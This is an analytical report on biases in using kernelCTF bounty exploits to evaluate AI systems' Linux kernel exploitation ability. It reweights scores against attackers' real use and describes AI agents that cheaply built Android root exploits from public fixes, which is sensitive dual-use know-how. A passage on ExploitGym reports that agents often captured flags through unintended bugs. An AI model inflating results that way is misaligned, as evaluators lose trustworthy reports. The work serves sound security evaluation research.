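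The burst of testing just after Copy Fail was published looks much more like people trying out an exploit someone else wrote than attackers using a bug they already knew about. Attackers could still have known about it for years, since the bug was nine years old.

The dates of a bug's first attack, fix and published exploit would help separate discovery from reuse:

- If the attack came before any fix or public report, the attacker found the bug or got it from someone who had.
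- If it came after the fix but before a published exploit, the attacker may have worked from the patch, as Pinto did for kernelCTF.
- If it came after a published exploit, the attacker probably reused the code, but may have had an exploit already.

Attacks can begin long before CISA lists a bug, so a bug listed after an exploit for it was published may still have been used earlier as a 0-day.

News reports and *Aftershock* mention public exploits for six of the 15 bugs: Copy Fail, CVE-2024-1086, CVE-2026-53362 and the three that CISA listed in September 2026. Four of those six are in network code. Only one of the other nine is known to be in network code, although three of the nine are unidentified. The network bugs in CISA's record may therefore be there largely because researchers published exploits for them. If so, the corpus resembles real attacks partly because attackers copied researchers,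 and that part of the resemblance is not evidence that attackers would pick the same bugs on their own.

There are too few cases here to draw a firm conclusion, and the older bugs probably have public exploits that these accounts don't mention. Even so, newly published exploits are worth close study for a defender who wants to know what criminals will try next month, though they are less useful for learning what a well-funded attacker is hiding.

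Kernel bugs that attackers probably discovered themselves are harder to identify. CISA (2025) listed CVE-2025-38352, a kernel race bug, in the same notice as a flaw in Android Runtime, the system that runs Android apps. This is weak evidence that someone combined the two against phones, because CISA often groups unrelated bugs and the notice also included a flaw in Sitecore's web software.

According to CISA's alert, attackers can combine the kernel bug CVE-2026-46300 with two other flaws to plant webshells (scripts for controlling a web server remotely) and run commands as root. A kernelCTF entry covers only the kernel part of such an attack.

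### Carrying Linux bugs over to Android

The shortage of phone drivers in the corpus would matter less if general Linux bugs could also be exploited on phones. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian tested this with AI agents that built Android exploits from public Linux fixes. The researchers narrowed the bugs down in stages.

| Stage | Bugs remaining |
|---|---|
| Kernel bugs with public CVEs, January 2024 to September 2026 | 10,301 |
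| In parts of the kernel that an ordinary app might reach | 1,233 |
| Might corrupt or leak memory | 612 |
| Passed checks on a particular Android kernel | 152 |
| Triggered from an app | 38 |
| Turned into a working exploit | 17 |

An exploit counted as working only if it started as an ordinary app, gained root, stopped Android's access-control system from enforcing its rules, and read a secret file. Shehada and Qian's software tested each one on a fresh virtual phone that the agent couldn't inspect. A separate AI reviewer then checked that the exploit used the intended bug. These conditions are stricter than kernelCTF's in one respect, because an Android app can reach much less of the kernel than an ordinary user on a server can.

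Fifteen of the 17 exploits worked in at least eight of ten runs. Of the other two, one worked in three runs and the other in one. When Shehada and Qian asked the agents to adapt the exploits to newer builds or neighbouring kernel versions, all 34 attempts succeeded. The median cost was about $12 for a newer build and $33 for a neighbouring version.

The researchers also tried nine of the exploits on real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones running older, unpatched software. Each worked on at least one phone, and 12 of the 14 combinations of bug, phone and Android version succeeded. They limited this test to nine because somebody had to reinstall and recover the phones by hand. Another eight exploits might not have done as well, but the result shows that the exploits were not limited to virtual phones.

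Some kernelCTF bugs could also be exploited on Android. Entrants had already used CVE-2024-36972 to win on both LTS and COS targets, and the agents built an exploit for it that worked in eight of ten runs on a virtual phone. They also exploited GhostLock, probably the bug behind Nebula Security's kernelCTF entry, on both Pixel models. They failed to exploit another kernelCTF bug, CVE-2026-23394, because they couldn't reliably win its race condition from an app.

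The attack on Bad Epoll, one of the few Android candidates in the Openwall post, nearly succeeded. An app gained root on a virtual phone and disabled the access controls. But the attack damaged the kernel so badly that later operations stalled, and the agent ran out of money before it could read the secret file. Shehada and Qian count this as a failure, but it suggests that the bug is dangerous on phones, and a person with more time might have completed the attack.

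Many other kernelCTF bugs would probably fail much earlier. Calif's packet-socket bug requires permission to handle raw network packets, which Android apps can't get through a user namespace. Shehada and Qian's first filter removes raw sockets for that reason. The agents tried and failed to trigger 114 bugs. Permission restrictions blocked more than 60% of these, and about 20% more needed kernel features that were switched off in the Android build.

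Bounty bugs may still carry over more often than the average kernel bug. In the Openwall post, about 8% of kernelCTF bugs were Android candidates, while only 1.5% of the CVEs in *Aftershock* reached the trigger tests. The criteria differ, so the ratio isn't reliable, but a higher rate for kernelCTF bugs would make sense because someone has already exploited each of them as an ordinary user, while many kernel CVEs can't be exploited at all.

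The study also probably understates how many Linux bugs work on Android. In 14 of the 21 failed exploit attempts, the agent reached its $1,250 spending limit before gaining root. In two more, it gained root locally but reached the limit while trying to make the exploit reliable. The agents also received no advice on methods. The 17 successes still cover the whole period since each of the two Pixel models went on sale, so an attacker with this system could have had a working exploit throughout without finding any new bugs.

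But *Aftershock* doesn't test the drivers that spyware vendors might prefer. Its first filter keeps only code in the core kernel that Google builds for all Android phones, which excludes the hardware drivers that manufacturers put in separate modules. The study therefore shows that phone attackers can manage without these drivers, but not whether they do. Attackers might still favor drivers because fewer people examine them, or because an exploit for a popular graphics chip works on phones from several manufacturers.

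The corpus's methods can also be relevant to phones. Shehada and Qian cite write-ups of kernelCTF exploits, including Quang Le's, as examples of at least five of the established methods that the agents used. Some methods that work on Google's servers therefore also work on Android, even where the original bug doesn't, though this doesn't prove that the agents learned them from the write-ups.

### Attacks missing from the record

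CISA can list only the attacks that somebody notices and reports, and kernel exploits are easy to miss. According to The Hacker News, Kaspersky warned that the Copy Fail exploit uses only legitimate requests to the kernel, which are hard to distinguish from normal activity. Published exploits should be easier to spot than private ones, because defenders can study the code and write tests for it.

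Uneven detection can badly distort the comparison. Suppose attackers use 40 private exploits for phone drivers and 20 published exploits for network bugs, and defenders notice 10% of the driver exploits and half of the network ones. The record then contains four driver bugs and ten network bugs. Drivers account for 67% of the exploits used but only 29% of those recorded, so the record would resemble the corpus more closely than real attacks do.

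Closer attention to phones has the opposite effect. Investigators looking for spyware concentrate on the phones of people such as journalists and activists, while a company whose rented server has been taken over may just delete it and set up a new one. If defenders in the same example noticed 70% of the driver exploits, the record would contain 28 driver bugs and ten network bugs, so drivers would make up 74% of it, more than their true share. Nobody has measured either detection rate, so the real record could overstate or understate drivers' share.

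Investigators are also more likely to find spyware aimed at well-known activists than the same spyware aimed at people who don't know where to take a suspicious phone. If vendors save different bugs for different targets, the record will overrepresent the bugs they use against people whose phones are more likely to be examined.

Many attackers never need a kernel bug. CISA filed none of the 20 newest entries in its June 2025 catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities under the Linux kernel. Most concerned routers, mail servers and other business software that attackers can reach over a network. Attackers who need more control can sometimes get it through flaws outside the kernel. In August 2026 CISA listed a privilege escalation flaw from 2015 in Red Hat's automatic bug-reporting tool (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds Red Hat, Linux Kernel, Ajax.NET Professional, Microsoft SQL Server*). SC Media's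 *CISA adds Android and Linux kernel flaws to exploited vulnerabilities catalog* covers another flaw outside the kernel, in the Android framework, which sits above it.

Servers probably offer more of these alternatives than phones do. An intruder who takes over a server program that already runs as root has nothing to gain from a kernel exploit, while a phone app starts in a tight sandbox. Phone bugs would therefore make up a larger share of kernel attacks than of attacks in general, even if defenders detected every attack. Server kernel bugs could still be dangerous, since attackers may have ignored them only because something easier was available.

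CISA's role probably makes it more likely to list bugs used against servers. It protects US government networks and relies on evidence that reaches it, so it may hear about an attack on a common business distribution sooner than about spyware on a phone abroad. Its alerts for CVE-2026-53362 mention Suse and Red Hat, two suppliers of business Linux. CISA listed that bug in August 2026, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026). People had publicly discussed its relevance to phones in July, and Shehada and Qian found it still unpatched on their Pixel models in mid-September.

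Android's security bulletins can't fill this gap on their own, because they left out most of the bugs that the agents exploited. A bug missing from the bulletins may still be dangerous on a phone, and one missing from both records may be in use unnoticed.

Ransomware attacks are easier to recognise than spyware attacks because ransomware users demand payment, while spyware vendors depend on staying hidden. The two bugs marked as used in ransomware are a program-loading bug from 2017 and an nftables bug with public exploit code, as one would expect if criminals use whatever is available. A table of named attackers will therefore include too many criminals with old exploits and too few vendors with new ones, which makes the 1-days in the corpus look more typical of attacks than they are.

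## How the filters combine, and what can be corrected

The bugs attackers use and the bugs submitted for bounties come from the same kernel, but they become public in different ways. Some arithmetic shows how much the two collections can differ and how much of that difference a tester can correct.

### The inclusion model

For a given type of bug, let *p*₁ be the chance that somebody finds it, *p*₂ the chance that a bug somebody has found then gets a working exploit on one of Google's targets, and so on through the six filters. Each chance applies only to bugs that have passed the earlier filters. The inclusion probability is the product:

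*I* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆.

Suppose a kernel has 1,000 exploitable bugs: 500 in network code, 300 in other core code such as memory management, and 200 in phone drivers. All the rates below are invented.

| Filter | Network | Other core code | Phone drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds the bug | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| An exploit works on a target | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| The finder chooses the bounty over a sale | 85% | 65% | – |
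| The exploit wins a reward slot | 55% | 45% | – |
| Google doesn't treat the bug as a duplicate | 95% | 95% | – |
| The researcher publishes | 90% | 90% | – |
| Inclusion probability | 10% | 4% | 0% |

Each filter lets through at least half of the network bugs, but only one in ten reaches the corpus. The duplicate rule removes few bugs in this example because a rejected duplicate is usually a bug that another researcher has already entered. The rule keeps a bug out of the corpus only when Google treats two different bugs as one, for instance because a single patch fixes both.

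The last two filters each pass network bugs and other core bugs at the same rate, so removing them would make the corpus larger without changing its mix of bugs.

The bounty captures 50 of the 500 network bugs, 12 of the 300 other core bugs and no driver bugs, for a total of 62. Suppose attackers use 5 of the network bugs (1%), 9 of the other core bugs (3%) and 12 of the driver bugs (6%).

| Type | Share of all bugs | Share of the corpus | Share of attackers' bugs | Corpus share divided by attackers' share |
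|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 50% | 81% | 19% | 4.2 |
| Other core code | 30% | 19% | 35% | 0.56 |
| Phone drivers | 20% | 0% | 46% | 0 |

In general, if a type makes up a share *S* of all bugs, its share of the corpus is

*C* = *S* × *I* / *T*,

where *T* is the sum of *S* × *I* over all the types, which makes the shares add up to one. If attackers use a fraction *U* of that type, its share of their bugs is *A* = *S* × *U* / *V*, where *V* is the corresponding sum for attackers. Dividing one by the other gives

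*C* / *A* = (*I* / *U*) × (*V* / *T*).

*V* / *T* is the same for every type, so the skew depends on the ratio of *I* to *U*. That ratio is 10 for network bugs and 1.33 for other core bugs, so compared with attackers' use, the corpus overstates network bugs relative to other core bugs by a factor of 7.5. How common a type is in the kernel doesn't affect this comparison. If the bounty captured only one bug in a thousand but favoured the same types as attackers, the corpus would be tiny, but its mix of types would still match the mix attackers use.

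### Reweighting an AI system's score

Suppose an AI system exploits 30 of the 50 network bugs in the corpus (60%) and 3 of the 12 other core bugs (25%). Its raw score is 33 out of 62, or 53%.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects the score by counting each bug in proportion to how many similar bugs it stands for. With an inclusion probability of 10%, each network bug stands for 10. Each of the other core bugs stands for 25. The weighted score is

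(30 × 10 + 3 × 25) / (50 × 10 + 12 × 25) = 375 / 800 = 47%.

This estimates how often the system would succeed across all 800 network and other core bugs. To estimate its success on the bugs attackers use, multiply each weight by the fraction that attackers use. The weights become 0.1 for network bugs (10 × 1%) and 0.75 for the others (25 × 3%), which gives

(30 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.75) / (50 × 0.1 + 12 × 0.75) = 5.25 / 14 = 37.5%.

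The same system therefore scores 53%, 47% or 37.5%, depending on which collection of bugs the score is supposed to describe.

For judging danger, weighting scores to match attackers' use is probably better than weighting them to match all known bugs, because the mix of known bugs is changing for reasons that have little to do with attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026), the number of CVEs fixed per kernel release rose from roughly 500 in much of the Linux 6.x series to more than 1,500 in version 7.2, mainly because people are searching the code with AI tools. Many of the new findings are low-priority bugs in obscure drivers, so a tester who matched all known bugs would give more and more influence to code that hardly anybody runs.

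Weighting towards attackers also doesn't require knowing any of the six pass rates. A tester can weight each type by its share of attackers' bugs divided by its share of the corpus, and this gives the same 37.5%. The corpus shares are public, but the tester also needs to know the attackers' mix, and the record of detected attacks gives only a distorted picture of that.

Weighting makes the result less precise, because a few rare bugs receive most of the weight. If the system had exploited one more of the 12 other core bugs, its raw score would have risen by 1.6 percentage points and its attacker-weighted score by 5.4. A standard measure of this loss of precision, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 27 here. The 62 bugs are therefore about as informative as 27 equally weighted ones.

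The correction can be small on real data. Pu and colleagues tested the K-REPRO system on 100 kernelCTF bugs, and it triggered 55% of the 84 network bugs and 10 of the 16 others (63%). Of the 12 Linux kernel bugs in CISA's listings with an identified component, five are in network code. Reweighting K-REPRO's results to match that mix raises its overall success rate only from 56% to 59%, because it did about equally well on both groups.

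That result is less reassuring than it looks, because it groups different kinds of bugs together as "elsewhere". The corpus's 16 bugs outside the network code come from servers, while CISA's listings outside the network code include two USB audio driver bugs. The corpus may contain nothing comparable to those drivers, so the estimate for driver bugs extrapolates from a different kind of code.

### Why phone drivers can't be weighted back in

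In the invented example, the phone drivers have an inclusion probability of zero, so their weight, 1 divided by 0, is undefined. Weighting can't correct for this because the corpus contains no driver bugs to weight. Giving extra weight to network bugs instead would require assuming that the AI system does as well on drivers as on network code, which is what needs to be tested.

It is still possible to work out the lowest and highest scores the system could have. Let *d* be its unknown success rate on driver bugs. Across all 1,000 bugs, its success rate is

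0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 25% + 0.2 × *d*,

which is 37.5% if it fails on every driver bug and 57.5% if it succeeds on every one. For the 26 bugs that attackers use, the expected number of successes is 5.25 among the network and other core bugs, plus 12 × *d*. The bounds are therefore 5.25 / 26 = 20% and 17.25 / 26 = 66%.

| Bugs the score describes | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Network and other core bugs that attackers use | 37.5% | 37.5% |
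| All 1,000 bugs | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| All bugs that attackers use | 20% | 66% |

The gap between the bounds always equals the missing type's share, which here is 20 percentage points for all bugs and 46 for attackers' bugs. Testing more network bugs would make the 60% figure more precise but would not narrow the gap.

These bounds are also too narrow, because they treat the attackers' mix and the success rates on the other two types as known exactly. They still represent the uncertainty better than a single figure would, and they show where further work would help most. Attackers in the example rely heavily on drivers, so even rough evidence about drivers would help more than another hundred network bugs.

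### What public data can show about each filter

Some of the six pass rates are much easier to learn than others.

| Filter | Status | Available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds the bug | Estimable | Overlap between finders, results of large AI searches | Bugs that every searcher misses |
| An exploit works on a target | Estimable | Google's published kernels and settings | Failed attempts |
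| The finder chooses the bounty | Hidden | A few leaks and court cases | Nearly all sales |
| The exploit wins a slot | Estimable | Winners and flag times | Losing entries |
| Google doesn't treat the bug as a duplicate | Estimable | Patches and the finders they credit | Rejected entries |
| The researcher publishes | Observable | Google's spreadsheet and repository | Reasons for gaps |
| Attackers use the bug | Hidden, apart from detected attacks | CISA's catalogue | Attacks nobody noticed |

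The best new evidence on finding bugs comes from the automated search behind OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the counts at each stage, which show how much each one filtered out. AI agents first chose about 7% of the code to audit, picking parts that matter for security and that ordinary users can reach. Other agents reported 2,308 possible bugs there, and a third group reproduced 1,724 of them. Further agents then built 1,169 working root exploits, which exploited 948 separate bugs.

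About 75% of the suspected bugs were reproducible, and at least 55% of those were exploitable. The exploitable share could be higher, because the agents attempted exploits only for the most promising bugs. About 19% of the exploits used the same bug as an earlier exploit. Nobody has comparable figures for human researchers, who rarely count the suspected bugs they abandon.

The same article reports that kernelCTF had accepted 26 confirmed 0-day exploits in 2026. Even if all 26 bugs were also exploitable on the desktop system that OpenAI attacked, they would equal less than 3% of the 948 bugs that one search found. An exploitable desktop bug's average chance of entering kernelCTF as a 0-day that year was therefore probably below 3%, and lower still if OpenAI missed many bugs. A bug that stays hidden can enter in a later year, so its lifetime chance is higher.

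OpenAI also ran the pipeline on an adapted version of kernelCTF's hardened kernel and got 21 root exploits for $32,936. The desktop run cost 37 times as much, so comparing its 948 bugs with these 21 exploits doesn't show what share of the bugs work on Google's targets. Each exploit cost about $1,570, compared with $1,279 on the desktop. This suggests the hardened target was only a little more difficult, but a short search may find the easiest bugs first. OpenAI could measure the target filter much better by checking how many of its 948 bugs are present and reachable in Google's builds, and reporting the result by component.

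Such a list would still reflect what one company's AI system is good at finding. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, studied a similar problem in eBPF, a feature for running small programs inside the kernel. They combined kernel fixes, syzbot reports and CVE records so that their results would depend less on any one source. In a test on Linux 5.10, they found that Syzkaller ran code in all the main parts of eBPF but found its bugs in a small subset of one part. A tool can therefore run code in a component without finding a typical sample of its bugs. Combining sources helps, but a bug that nobody has found will be missing from all of them.

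### When the filters depend on each other

Multiplying the six chances gives the exact chance that a bug passes all six filters, as long as each chance applies to the bugs that passed the earlier filters. The result can be wrong if someone measures the rates on separate groups of exploits and multiplies them as if they were independent.

Reliability shows why. Suppose half of all working exploits are reliable and half are fragile. Brokers pay well for reliable exploits, so only 50% of those go to the bounty, compared with 90% of the fragile ones. Once entered, 80% of the reliable exploits win a slot and 20% of the fragile ones do. Averaging over all exploits gives a 70% chance of choosing the bounty and a 50% chance of winning, and multiplying these gives 35%. The correct figure is

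0.5 × 50% × 80% + 0.5 × 90% × 20% = 29%.

The shortcut overestimates the figure because the exploits most likely to win are the ones most often sold to brokers. Exploits that people do enter have a 41% chance of winning, so the correct figure is 70% × 41%. A count of entrants and winners would therefore be more useful than a laboratory test of how fast exploits run.

In this example, 69% of the winning exploits are reliable, compared with 50% of all working exploits. If nobody sold to brokers, 80% of the winners would be reliable. Races favor reliable exploits and sales remove them, so a corpus can look fairly balanced even when both filters are strong. If brokers lost interest in Linux exploits, the share of reliable exploits would rise without any change to Google's rules.

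Nebula Security's exploit for the GhostLock bug earned $92,337 from kernelCTF, and the features that made it valuable there would also make it valuable to an attacker or almost any other buyer. It is reliable and needs no special privileges. According to ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw*, it gains root in about five seconds and forms the second half of a chain that starts in the Firefox browser. Daniel Bechenea, a security manager quoted in the article, points out that when an unreliable exploit crashes the machine, the attacker loses access.

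Reliable exploits aren't always fast, so reliability and speed need separate measurements. Lee Jia Jie's exploit was reliable but slow in his own tests, though The Hacker News noted that nobody had independently reproduced those tests.

Slots create a different kind of dependence, because one exploit's success reduces another's chances. OpenAI estimated that its 21 exploits would earn about $1.5 million if kernelCTF accepted them, almost exactly 21 times the full LTS reward of $71,337. But kernelCTF has only one LTS winner every two to four weeks, so collecting all 21 rewards would take 42 to 84 weeks even if OpenAI won every race. Maintainers could fix some of the bugs in the meantime.

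A bug is also more likely to enter the corpus when more people find it. If each finder independently has a 10% chance of getting it in, a bug with five finders has a 41% chance. The same-day reports of AI-found bugs that Help Net Security covered suggest that bugs AI tools find easily could come to dominate the corpus. Weights based on entries from 2024 would then no longer fit.

This limits how much weighting by type can correct. If the network bugs in the corpus are easier to exploit than other network bugs, a weighted score will still be too high. A tester can define narrower types, but will soon have too few bugs in each. Splitting 100 bugs by five components, two levels of reliability, two levels of speed and whether the exploit needs user namespaces gives 40 groups, with an average of 2.5 bugs each.

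### Reporting results by type

The easiest remedy is for evaluators to publish success rates for each type of bug, along with the number of bugs tested. They already have the results, and the published kernelCTF entries give the type of many of the bugs. Others could then reweight these rates when better evidence about attacks appears.

The groups would often be too small to estimate a success rate precisely. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of the 193 kernel bugs in ExploitGym. If those bugs were split evenly into five types, it would average about 4 successes out of 39 per type, and the true rate for a type with that result could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 24%.

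Evaluators would also need to check which bug an agent used. Across ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended bug for only 157 of them. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 210 and 120. OpenAI had the same problem on a smaller scale. Human reviewers found that 20 of 200 claimed exploits had reached root through a different unpatched bug. An agent given a driver bug might succeed through the network code, and evaluators who didn't check would wrongly count the result as a driver exploit.

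### Adding driver bugs and bugs from real attacks

When the corpus has no bugs of a given type, only new test cases can fill the gap. In the invented example, if testers added 20 driver bugs and the AI system exploited five, its success rate on driver bugs would plausibly be between about 11% and 47%. The bounds on its success rate against attackers' bugs would then narrow from 20–66% to about 25–42%, which removes almost two-thirds of the uncertainty caused by the missing type.

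Wang and colleagues list the absence of Android among ExploitGym's limitations. There are many candidates to add, since the thesis *kernel security in the wild* reports widespread known vulnerabilities in Android device drivers.

Building the tests is the hard part. *KernJC* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that public databases sometimes list the wrong kernel versions for a bug, and that many bugs can't be reproduced with default settings. KernelCTF entries come with a known build and a working exploit, but someone adding an old driver bug may have to reconstruct both. Some drivers also have to be tested on real phones, which testers must reset after every crash.

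Testers would have to choose from public driver bugs, which may differ from the ones that spyware vendors keep secret. Bugs from confirmed attacks are more relevant, but there are few of them, so a score of 50% on the 15 Linux kernel bugs in CISA's listings would be uncertain by about 25 points either way. Reporting scores on these bugs separately would be better than mixing them with kernelCTF bugs, since a combined score would depend on how many of each the testers included.

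### Recording losing and duplicate entries

Google could learn more about the slot filter by keeping a short record of every valid flag, including those that earn nothing. Entrants would only need to report the component, the general type of bug, whether the exploit uses user namespaces, and how long it takes. If 40 race bugs produced 6 winners and 60 other bugs produced 30, the pass rates would be 15% and 50%, showing that race bugs were underrepresented among the winners.

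For Google, this would mean an extra form and some staff time. Requiring a flag would keep out most of the invalid reports that led Google to pause its open-source bounty. It's harder to give researchers a reason to fill in the form. Someone who plans to enter the same bug in the next slot won't want to reveal even the component, so Google would have to keep the details private until a patch is out, and perhaps pay a small fee.

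The record would also omit everyone who stopped before capturing a flag, as Alexander Popov did when he set aside the bug he later described for PT SWARM.

### Asking organisers for anonymous counts

Contest organisers and companies that buy bugs know how many Linux kernel exploits they receive, reject and turn away. They could publish yearly totals by broad type without naming any bug or researcher. For example, TyphoonPwn's organisers could say how many of its 11 Linux entrants in 2026 withdrew and how many never got a turn, which would show how much work the contest leaves unseen.

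Collecting these totals would take little work, but publishing small numbers can reveal sensitive information. If a contest reported a single unpatched bug in one component, other people would know where to look. Organisers could wait to publish the totals until maintainers have fixed the bugs, or combine types with fewer than five entries, though combining them would hide the rare types that researchers most need to count.

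Brokers are unlikely to take part because their business depends on secrecy, and nobody could check their figures if they did. Their purchases will probably remain the least certain part of the model. Counts from everyone else would still help researchers estimate how many sales could explain a gap in the corpus, because they could subtract the exploits that lost a race to submit, failed on Google's targets or went to another contest.
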